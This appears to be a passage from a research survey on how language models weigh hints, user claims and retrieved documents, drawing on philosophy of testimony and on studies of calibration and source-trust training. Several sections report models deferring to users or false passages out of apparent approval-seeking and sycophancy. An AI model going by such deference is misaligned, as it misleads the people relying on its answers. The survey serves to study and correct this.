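Guo and colleagues suggest how training could make a model follow any hint, including one from a dog. Suppose training rewards the model whenever it picks the option named in a hint, and penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, it raises the log-odds of the hinted option by the reward divided by the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.6, the increase is 1.67, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3.

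This increase compares the model before and after training on the same hinted question. Experiments on finished models compare something else, namely the trained model's answers with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two with an equation:

final shift = A + B − C

A is how much the hint shifted the model's log-odds before training. B is how much training changed its log-odds on the question with the hint, and C is how much training changed them on the same question without it. C can be nonzero because the model uses the same weights for both versions of the question.

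Suppose a source is useless and the model initially ignores it, so A is 0. The model gives option B a 30% chance, with or without the hint. Training then has these effects:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 30% (log-odds −0.85) | 41% (log-odds −0.35) |
| Useless source names B | 30% (log-odds −0.85) | 69% (log-odds +0.82) |

Training raised the log-odds by 1.67 with the hint and by 0.50 without it, so the final shift is 0 + 1.67 − 0.50 = 1.17. Someone who tested only the finished model would underestimate how much training had strengthened its response to the hint.

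The equation is true by definition for any kind of training, so it can't by itself show that rewards caused the deference. Guo and colleagues therefore built a small model in which they could measure all three parts. It learned the answers to 800 artificial four-option questions and how to respond to two sources. The useful source was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1, and the useless source was right 25% of the time, which justifies no shift. At first the model responded to both almost exactly as it should.

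They then rewarded the model equally for following either source, with the reward and penalty from the example above. After 5,000 training steps, the useless source substantially influenced its answers, and the useful source influenced them even more. If training had reached the best balance and the unhinted answers had not changed, the shifts would have been 1.67 for the useless source and 2.67 for the useful one. The model would then have treated the useless source as if it were right 64% of the time, and the useful one as if it were right 83% of the time.

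A model rewarded for following a useless source learns to follow it, as expected. The more informative finding is that its answers to unhinted questions also changed considerably, although it saw none of these questions during the second stage. These changes help explain why some questions are more susceptible to hints than others, whichever source gives the hint. The two sources' shifts had a correlation of about 0.8 across questions and options, but only 0.32 once Guo and colleagues removed the effect of the changes on unhinted questions. In a second version of the experiment, the model's initial response to hints already varied by question, and removing the same effect lowered the correlation only from 0.91 to 0.87.

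The small model's results resemble those of the real models, which were influenced too much by hints from both a professor and a dog, but more by the professor's. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the 5,000-step version for its similarity to the real models' curves. They also say the experiment does not establish what caused the real models' behaviour.

An equal reward also doesn't explain why the real models responded so little to a predictor's stated accuracy. At the best balance, an equal reward adds the same amount to every shift, and the change on unhinted questions is the same for every source. Neither effect would reduce the difference between the shifts produced by a good predictor and a bad one. The models must have been insensitive to stated accuracy before any such training, or lost that sensitivity in some other way.

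The account shows how overweighted updating could arise, but not where the reward comes from. Raters might prefer replies that agree with the user, as the approval-seeking explanation holds. Or training tasks might reward answers taken from a supplied document because the document is usually right, which would produce default trust. Measuring A, B and C in the released versions of OLMo 3, with hints from users and from documents, would show at which training stage each kind of deference grows. If preference training increased only the response to users, that would favour approval-seeking. If training on example replies increased the response to both, default trust would be the better explanation.

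## How much a model ought to trust what it is told

Training can make a model more or less trusting, but this is a fault only if the model ends up trusting its sources too much or too little. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how far people should trust testimony, meaning a claim that a source offers for someone else to believe. Their arguments support giving an anonymous page some weight. They give less support to two simple rules that researchers have built into tests of models: that a model should assume the page is true, and that it should ignore the page when it conflicts with something else.

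### Hume's followers and Reid's followers

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people should keep relying on each other. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. The dispute is about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker.

Hume's followers hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. On this view, if a friend tells you he has a new puppy, you may believe him because you have seen for yourself that his earlier claims were true.

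Followers of Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Some of his modern followers add that a hearer must also stay alert for defeaters.

Each side can point to a case that the other handles badly. If you ask a stranger in a new country the way to your hotel, believing the answer seems reasonable even though you know almost nothing about the stranger, so Hume's rule looks too strict. Reid's rule looks too lenient when a random blogger makes a claim that you have no particular reason to doubt, because believing it seems rash.

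The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes a compromise in which the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but the speaker must also actually be reliable. A model can meet only the hearer's condition, because the reliability of its sources depends largely on whoever chose the collection it searches.

### A reader that cannot ask where a page came from

The blogger example is close to the usual case for a model that answers from search results. The model often receives a passage with no author or date, and it can't question the writer.

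Hume's rule is harder for a language model to satisfy than for a person. You can visit your friend and see the puppy, but a model learned mostly from other people's writing, so when it checks a page against what it learned, it is mostly checking testimony against other testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar circle for people who try to show that testimony in general is reliable. They need Bill to confirm what Alice told them, Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, and then Alice again to confirm that Carly is.

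Models can sometimes avoid this circularity by doing a calculation or running a program. But Hume's rule, applied strictly, would cast doubt on most of what a model learned in training as well as on the text in its prompt, so it gives no reason to trust the model's memory over the prompt.

Reid's case for trusting others by default depends on people tending to be honest and having a sense of when to doubt. But an anonymous page may be an advertisement, a hoax or the output of another model, and many models make little use of signs that a source is unreliable, even when they can detect them.

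Lackey's best-known example against Reid's rule is even more like an anonymous web page. Aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report but doesn't know whether aliens write the truth. A web page is less mysterious than the notebook, because readers usually know something about pages of that kind.

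The same sort of knowledge explains why trusting the stranger seems reasonable. Someone walking near your hotel probably knows the streets and gains nothing by lying. Believing an investment tip from the same stranger would be foolish. A model should therefore weight an anonymous page by how reliable similar pages have been on similar questions. It can estimate that reliability, which the Bayesian benchmark requires, without knowing who wrote the page.

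Some philosophers hold the assurance view of testimony, on which a speaker who tells you something gives you their word, and this assurance supports your belief without being evidence. That could be a reason for a model to trust users more than documents, because a user addresses the model directly and someone who writes a web page does not. Lackey objects that someone who overhears the conversation seems just as entitled to believe the speaker, provided they know as much about the speaker as you do. If she is right, a user's claim deserves extra weight only when the user is likely to know more, as people usually do about their own lives.

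### Trust with vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that trust depends on constant low-level checking, and that this vigilance is opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other people not to bump into us but still watch where they are going, and pay more attention when someone seems distracted or aggressive.

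Sperber and colleagues challenge the idea that people trust by default and check only when circumstances call for it. They point out that a hearer must already be vigilant to recognise those circumstances.

People seem to check a claim more carefully when it has consequences, which is a sensible policy for a model too. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which seemed to show that people accept a claim first and check it later. But the participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they no longer found automatic acceptance.

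A good informant must be competent and benevolent, and either quality can vary with the situation. In Sperber and colleagues' example, Joan is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Even three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who mean well and have been right before.

More vigilance is not always better. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) points out that people who read AI output take on its errors if they check too little, but redo the work the system was meant to save if they check everything. The paper also distinguishes a reader's sensitivity, or how well they tell sound claims from unsound ones, from their criterion, or how readily they trust. A model that becomes more sceptical without becoming more sensitive will reject more true claims as well as more false ones. This may have happened when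 system prompts against sycophancy made models less willing to follow textbooks as well as users.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that testimony is reliable largely because hearers check it. If so, Reid's default trust is reasonable partly because other people are not too trusting. No one would check pages written mainly for models unless the models did, and anyone who could profit from a false claim would have a reason to write such pages. A model that trusts new web pages as much as past pages deserved may therefore trust them too much.

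When a model has little information about a source, it has to rely on checking the content. GPT-4o did this when it rejected a document that gave a drug's maximum dose as 300 mg instead of 30 mg. This works less well on obscure subjects, where the model has little knowledge to compare with the claim.

### When a page contradicts the model

Researchers who test models have made different choices about what counts as a good response. Soudani and colleagues assume that the text is true and contains no contradictions about the question. They also treat a model's uncertainty as a proxy for whether its answer is correct, so uncertainty should fall when a model switches to the answer the text supports.

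In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues also treat retrieved text as normally the authority in a RAG system, ahead of the model's own knowledge, because the world changes after training ends. Their three rules limit that authority. Noise invariance requires that irrelevant passages change nothing. Conflict independence applies if any passage supports a wrong answer, and parametric fallback applies if none supports the right one. In both cases, the model should give roughly the answer and confidence it would give with no passages.

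A model can't apply conflict independence or parametric fallback exactly without the correct answer, so in practice it has to rely on detecting disagreement. Liu and colleagues, in defending conflict independence, apply it both to passages that contradict each other and to passages that contradict what the model learned in training.

Both norms are closer to Reid's view than to Hume's, since neither requires a reason to trust a page in the first place. They differ over defeaters, which are reasons to withdraw that trust. Soudani and colleagues assume there are none, whereas under conflict independence a single contradiction cancels the retrieved text's authority.

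Suppose Manchester United moves to a new stadium, New Park, after a model's training ends. Without a search, the model gives Old Trafford a 70% probability and three alternatives, including New Park, 10% each. A search then returns one page, which reports the move. Under the axioms, if the model switches to New Park, its confidence in that answer should exceed the 70% it gave Old Trafford. Under conflict independence, as originally defended, the model should instead stay with Old Trafford at 70%.

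The Bayesian benchmark gives a different answer for each level of reliability:

| How often pages of this kind are right | Confidence in New Park | Confidence in Old Trafford |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 58% |
| 70% | 44% | 44% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% |
| 87.5% | 70% | 23% |
| 95% | 86% | 11% |

The axioms' advice is right only if such pages are correct more than 87.5% of the time, and the advice to fall back is exactly right only if the pages are no better than chance. If they are correct 80% of the time, the model should switch its answer to New Park but give it a probability of only 57%, which neither norm allows.

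Because the axioms assume that the page is true, they also can't detect misplaced trust. Suppose the page about New Park is a hoax. When the test checks answers against the page instead of an answer key, a model that gives the hoax's answer and becomes very confident satisfies the axioms. The assumption is still useful with passages known to contain the right answer, where researchers can test whether a measure of uncertainty responds to support at all.

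Falling back on the model's own knowledge has the opposite fault, since it discards good corrections when that knowledge is outdated. Liu and colleagues accept that contradictory passages may be right and that a model's knowledge may be stale. They present the rule as a trade-off that favours cautious confidence over picking the correct side. But they do not distinguish conflicts caused by a change in the facts from other conflicts. If the search also returned an old page that placed the club at Old Trafford, the rule would send the model back to its own outdated answer, even if the dates on the two pages explained the disagreement.

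The rule also ignores how many pages support each answer. Suppose two independent pages name New Park and one names Old Trafford, and each is right 80% of the time. The model in the example should then give New Park a 63% probability, but the rule would keep Old Trafford at 70%.

Falling back made more sense in the *NOVA* experiments. Liu and colleagues put one correct passage next to two false ones, so there was little reason to trust the passages. After they trained four models on the rules, average accuracy held steady or improved in three of them. Falling back would probably do more harm with a search engine that returns mostly true pages, or on questions about recent events.

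The rule is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues write that a model facing contradictory passages should either express high uncertainty or return to its own knowledge. A model that knows almost nothing about the question would be uncertain either way, but one that was already 95% sure of its answer would have to choose between expressing high uncertainty and staying 95% sure.

### Judging the update, not the outcome

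Suppose a model reads two equally credible-looking pages from the same site, each reporting that a different club has moved to a new stadium. One report is true and the other is a hoax. If we judged the model by whether its answers were right, it would have to believe the true report and reject the hoax, but no reader could tell which was which from the information available. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available at the time.

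Judging by outcomes also rewards luck. In one of Lackey's examples, an eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and believes it is there. She is right, because the drops happen not to have affected her, but she had good reason to doubt what she saw. A model that ignores a reliable correction and turns out to be right has reasoned no better than Persia. Kubsch applies the same standard to people who read AI output.

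Outcomes over many cases can still show whether a model gives a source the right weight. If a model is 57% confident in answers it takes from a certain kind of page, and 80% of those answers are right, it is giving those pages too little weight. But the test has to contain true and false claims in realistic proportions, unlike the tests in which every suggestion was wrong.

The evidence available to a model includes whatever it could easily have checked, so judging the model by that evidence doesn't excuse carelessness. If an analyst's report gives an impossible confidence interval, a model that could recognise the flaw but still gives the report full weight has made a mistake, even if the analyst's estimate later proves correct.

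### Reporting a document and answering a question

So far the question has been how confident a model should be about the world, but someone who asks for a summary of a page wants to know what the page contains. If the page gives Wembley as Manchester United's home ground, an accurate summary should do so too, perhaps with a note that this is wrong. A model can reasonably be 99% sure that the page names Wembley and only 5% sure that the club plays there.

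People make a similar distinction when they listen. Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners understand a speaker by interpreting the words as if they were going to accept them, without necessarily accepting them.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether models distinguish between these tasks. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers and identified which answer each model already favoured. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might favour the answer that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, one of the moons of Mars. A plausible contradicting passage would attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a witch's dance party.

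The right response depended on the task. In one task, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In others, it had to answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, or present both views. Contradictions made little difference to copying, the task closest to summarising, but lowered performance on the others.

When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. So in both cases it still relied partly on the source it was supposed to ignore.

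Sun and colleagues counted an answer as correct in this task only if it matched the model's original view, so the fall to 33.7% does not show that GPT-5.2 became worse at finding the truth. The plausible passages came from datasets in which the competing answers also had factual support. GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, but some of the passages may have given it good reason to change its mind.

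Models that grade other models' answers can also confuse the two tasks. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model's answer repeated the advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its job was to check whether the answer matched the reference answer.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* varied only the instructions. Five models answered 100 questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The second set of instructions also warned that the document might contain errors, so the warning may account for part of the drop.

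The same paper placed a false sentence before each of 450 questions, with no instructions about how to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 98% of the time. The models may have treated the sentence as something the user wanted them to use, which is often a fair reading of such a prompt. That possibility makes their confidence hard to interpret, because a 95% rating could be reasonable as confidence that the supplied text supports the answer but far too high as confidence that the answer is true. Studies of confidence inflation need to specify in the prompt which kind of confidence the model should report.

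## How to correct and train a model's trust in sources

Telling a model to check its sources tends to lower its trust in good ones as well as bad ones. Training has worked somewhat better, but most training methods teach a model to notice missing or contradictory text, and few teach it how much to trust a particular kind of source.

### Prompts that ask the model to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three system prompts on the workplace threads in which an analyst disagrees with everyone else. The first was a general instruction to think carefully and evaluate every source critically. The second was a statistical instruction to verify that each source's numbers were consistent and flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the exact checks that would expose the flaws, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. Writing that checklist requires already knowing the flaws, so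 its results show the most we could expect from a prompt.

The general prompt made little difference and, if anything, slightly raised the analyst's influence. The statistical prompt lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.15 to 0.24 in four of the six models, but in three of those four it lowered the influence of valid statistics by about as much. Only Claude Opus 4.5 responded selectively, and its drop was 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. The table shows how the checklist changed the source preference index, which measures the analyst's influence.

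| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective discernment, meaning less trust in impossible statistics without less trust in valid ones. That is a strict standard, and the checklist did help all six models tell the two apart. In GPT-5.4, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with almost no loss of trust in valid ones. But Opus and Sonnet also lost much of their trust in valid statistics, and Qwen and OLMo gave impossible statistics more weight than before.

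Less specific prompts have helped less. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle contradictory documents, reports a small trial in which gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

Liu and colleagues put their *NOVA* rules for noisy passages in the prompt. Average ECE across four models fell from 0.405 to 0.350, but average AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.64. The models had been overconfident, and the rules probably reduced ECE by lowering their confidence in general, without making them better at recognising which answers were wrong.

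### Adjusting the result from outside

Another approach is to leave the model alone and correct its measured uncertainty. Soudani and colleagues ask the model each question with and without the document, then multiply the uncertainty of the answer it gives with the document by

k₄ − (k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂)

E is the probability, according to a classifier, that the two answers mean the same thing. R₁ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the document supports the answer the model gave without it, and R₂ is the same score for the answer it gave with it. The researchers chose the constants on a separate set of questions, looking for values that satisfied their axioms and raised AUROC. The best version gets its support scores from a fact-checking model called MiniCheck and sets k₁ and k₂ to 0.05, k₃ to 0.90 and k₄ to 1.20. If we treat every score as exactly 0 or 1, the correction works like this:

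| What happens | E | R₁ | R₂ | Uncertainty multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps an answer the document supports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| It switches to an answer the document supports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| It keeps an answer the document contradicts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| It drops a supported answer for an unsupported one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| It keeps its answer after an unrelated document | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

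For Llama2-chat with passages from Contriever, this raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the dataset and the uncertainty measure. On Natural Questions, for example, the AUROC for the number of distinct meanings rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

Almost all of the correction depends on R₂, whether the document supports the final answer. When a search returns mostly true pages, such support is a good sign that the answer is right, as it was for the search agents whose correct answers tended to share words with a retrieved document. But if the model answers "Wembley" because of a false page, the formula cuts its uncertainty by 70%. On Natural Questions, when Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer, its predictive entropy rose in 48% of cases before the correction but in only 37% after it, perhaps because some of the retrieved passages supported the wrong answer. The formula also doesn't distinguish an unrelated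 page from a contradicting one, since neither supports the answer.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, try to catch false passages with a debate between copies of one model. A defender reads the passage and argues for its answer. A critic, who sees only the question, argues for the answer the model gave without the passage. A judge reads the debate and decides whether the passage is reasonable. If it is, the system gives the passage's answer. If not, it gives the model's own answer if the model's confidence in that answer was at least 90%, and otherwise declines to answer.

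The researchers tested this on 600 questions from *ClashEval*, half with a correct passage and half with an altered one. The table shows the share of right answers under an ordinary four-example prompt and under the debate.

| Model | Correct passage, ordinary prompt | Correct passage, debate | Altered passage, ordinary prompt | Altered passage, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 96% | 9% | 30% |
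| GPT-4o | 99% | 95% | 42% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100% | 95% | 16% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99% | 91% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 95% | 10% | 28% |

The debate had the best combined score of the methods compared in four of the five models. The exception was Sonnet, which lost more on correct passages than it gained on altered ones. The scores for altered passages may be slightly too high. GPT-4o's score corresponds to 159 right answers out of 291, so the calculation seems to omit nine of the 300 questions, perhaps those the system declined to answer. Counting them as wrong would lower the score to 53%.

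A longer debate can also make the judge readier to accept a passage, whether or not it is true. In a simpler version, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions with correct passages rose from 70% after one round to 96% after five. With altered passages, its accuracy fell from 57% to 45%.

The debate produces an answer but not a confidence level. Once the judge accepts a passage, the result is the same whether the model's confidence in its own answer was 20% or 99%. The critic is also least useful on obscure subjects, where it lacks the information to argue against the passage.

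An earlier method, CalibRAG, uses a separate forecasting model to predict how likely an answer based on a given document is to be right. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieved 20 documents for each training question and had a language model write guidance from each one. Another model played a user who relied on the guidance and made ten decisions. If seven were right, the document's label was 70%. After training on about 21,000 such examples, the forecasting model could score a document before the answering model wrote anything. The system uses the document with the highest score, and can reword the search if no document scores above 50%.

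On HotpotQA, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.11 and an accuracy of 42.4%, compared with 0.25 and 38.5% when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents by relevance. The ECE comparison favors CalibRAG because it treats the relevance scores as confidence. Still, Jang and colleagues trained the forecaster on documents that varied in how often they led to right answers, so it can pick up any sign of unreliability in the text, but not one that depends on the text's source.

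### Training on good and bad passages

Liu and colleagues built the training data for *NOVA* from HotpotQA questions, each with a group of three passages. Some groups contained the correct passage and at least one that contradicted it. Others contained the correct passage with unrelated or merely on-topic ones, and the rest had no correct passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful and false passages.

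The model in training then wrote several replies to each question. In every reply, it had to judge whether each passage could answer the question, and whether the group as a whole consistently pointed to an answer. Only then did it give its own answer and a confidence. Liu and colleagues filtered the replies in five steps:

1. They discarded replies without a readable answer, confidence and reasoning.
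2. They discarded replies that misjudged the passages.
3. They kept only replies whose reasoning applied the relevant *NOVA* rule.
4. For each question, they chose the reply whose confidence came closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong.
5. They balanced the three kinds of passage group.

About 2,000 examples remained, and the model learned to imitate them. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its honest confidence is 60%, but the filter in the fourth step prefers a reply with 100% confidence that happens to be right. The trained models could have learned to give only very high or very low confidence, though Liu and colleagues report that the models' confidence became more evenly spread.

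The table gives averages over four models. Answer-only training used the same answers and confidence figures without the judgements and reasoning.

| Method | ECE, three passages | AUROC, three passages | ECE, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 | 0.277 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 | 0.229 |
| Answer-only training | 0.406 | 0.65 | 0.261 |
| *NOVA* | 0.296 | 0.73 | 0.198 |

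Liu and colleagues report that ECE fell by 10.9% in-domain and 8.0% out-of-domain. These figures are percentage points. ECE fell from 40.5 to 29.6 and from 27.7 to 19.8, which are relative reductions of 27% and 29%. The 39.0% reduction they report with passages retrieved by Contriever is relative (from 0.49 to 0.30). The "out-of-domain" tests used five passages instead of three, on two of the same datasets. The "in-domain" result is a better test of generalisation than its name suggests, because the training questions came only from HotpotQA and the tests also covered three other datasets.

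Unlike the rules in the prompt, training improved AUROC, so it did more than lower every confidence figure. The judgements seem to matter, since answer-only training barely helped on three passages. But when passages contradict each other, *NOVA* trains the model to fall back on its own knowledge. It does not teach the model which passage to believe, for example that a reference work is usually more reliable than a forum post.

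An earlier training method does teach the model to choose between its own answer and a passage in the prompt. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the model on pairs of explanations. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Wembley" and a passage correctly names Old Trafford. The researchers ask the model to explain why the passage is right, and use its response as the preferred explanation. They then tell the model, falsely, that the passage is wrong and its own answer is right, ask it to explain why, and use that response as the rejected explanation. When the model is right and the passage is wrong, they reverse the procedure. Training then makes the preferred explanations more likely relative to the rejected ones.

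In one example, a passage falsely presented Richard Daley as the mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, Llama-3-8B recalled that he had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but still answered "Philadelphia". After training, it answered "Chicago".

Huang and colleagues averaged accuracy with true passages and accuracy with false ones. Training raised this average from 53.5% to 62.4% across six datasets. On TriviaQA, accuracy with false passages rose from 34% to 61%, close to the 70% the model scored with no passage, while accuracy with true passages fell from 87% to 85%. On *ClashEval*, accuracy with false passages rose only from 11% to 13%, but Llama could answer just 19% of those questions without a passage, so it had little knowledge of its own to rely on.

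This training can teach the model to argue confidently for a conclusion that the evidence available at the time did not support, because the researchers tell it the right answer before it writes an explanation. The training also improves the model's choice of answer without testing whether its confidence in that answer is reasonable.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) trains models to choose between retrieved text and their own knowledge, using transcripts of debates that include the points at which a debater changes its answer. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards a model when each claim it makes is consistent with the evidence supplied. This should reduce made-up claims, but on its own it would also reward a model for accurately repeating a false page, so the model needs some other reason to reject the page.

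### Training on a source's record

A model that can't check a claim can still judge the source by its past accuracy. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Epistemic Context Learning*, using groups of models that answer the same questions. The model being trained saw five earlier questions with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' answers to it. In the first experiments, the model had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong.

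The researchers began with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right final answers. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5% on a set of maths problems. They then swapped the peers' reliability on the final question, so the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model had apparently learned to judge the answers and ignore who gave them. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, so the model had trouble rejecting an answer that nobody disputed.

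Their solution splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the past questions and writes a profile of each peer, ending with the name of the most reliable one. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the original history. It gets one reward for naming the right peer and another for the right final answer. Accuracy on the maths problems rose to 100% with both rewards, compared with 94.6% with the same two stages but a reward only for the final answer.

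Separating the stages was essential. Adding the reward for naming the reliable peer to ordinary one-stage training lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 75.7%. The model could still earn that reward without studying the record, by guessing from the new answers which peer was reliable.

In the main tests, the model had four peers. In the adversarial version, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three gave plausible wrong ones. When the model couldn't see the peers' reasoning, Qwen 3-4B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was 67.5% with two-stage training and 47.5% with no access to the peers' history. Larger models gained from the two-stage procedure without any training; Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%.

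These gains are less certain than they look. Gemini improved by four answers on a GPQA test of only 40 questions. The comparison model had no history to use, so some of the gain came from having the information at all. One peer was always right, whereas real sources are reliable to different degrees. The experiments also measured accuracy, not confidence, so they don't show whether a model would trust a source that is right 80% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time, or how much more.

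Relying on a record also creates a risk, because a source could build up a good reputation and then exploit it. When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability, the accuracy of models using the two-stage procedure fell sharply, by more than 40 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which had no extra training. This drop confirms that the models were using the record.

Web pages rarely come with such a record, but they give clues about which reports are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains models to grade an answer partly on whether its sources are independent and how it handles conflicts between them. When these grades were used as the reward for training a model that answered from a fixed set of search results, its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. This training targets double counting,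 where a model treats three copies of one report as three independent reports, but the judge's score doesn't measure calibration.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating the right confidence. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a question, gives its source's answer, and that source is right 60% of the time. Training charges it the Brier loss, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If it reports 95%, the expected loss is

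0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.3625

If it reports 60%, the expected loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.24

Stating 60% gives the lowest loss. Stating 95% instead raises the loss by the square of the exaggeration, (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this loss to the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer, so it encourages confident guessing. Theirs is

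reward = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states.

Under this reward, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p as its confidence, so a 60% answer earns 0.36 and a 90% answer earns 0.81. The model can't exploit the reward by stating 0% confidence in an answer that is sure to be wrong, because that answer earns nothing even though it is perfectly calibrated.

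The logarithmic loss does not have this property. If it replaced the Brier loss, an honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 the model would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. With the usual reward, it reached 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was almost the same (62.1%), but ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. The untrained model's ECE on those datasets was 0.40, so training with the usual reward had made calibration worse on them.

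Each training prompt contained eight paragraphs, of which two, one or none had facts needed for the answer, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. But the design did not vary whether the paragraphs were true, so it did little to teach the model when to distrust them.

A Brier reward teaches a model how much to trust different sources only if their reliability varies during training and the model can see some sign of the difference. Suppose half of the training passages come from reference works that are right 90% of the time, and half from forums that are right 30% of the time. If the model can't tell them apart, its best policy is to report 60% confidence for both, with an average loss of 0.24. If it can, reporting 90% for the reference works and 30% for the forums lowers the average loss to 0.15, and this reduction is its only incentive to distinguish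 the sources.

If every source in training is right 95% of the time, the model has no incentive to judge how reliable each source is, because the best report is always 95%, whatever the passage looks like. The model would be perfectly calibrated in training, but when it later meets a source that is right 60% of the time, it will probably still report 95% and incur the loss of 0.3625.

The sign of reliability also has to indicate reliability outside training. If sources with detailed statistics are always more accurate in the training data, the model will learn to trust detailed statistics, including impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley suggest training on data whose premises are sometimes invalid, so that a model has to verify them. With a Brier reward, checking an interval would then increase the model's reward whenever the result of the check predicted which answers were wrong.

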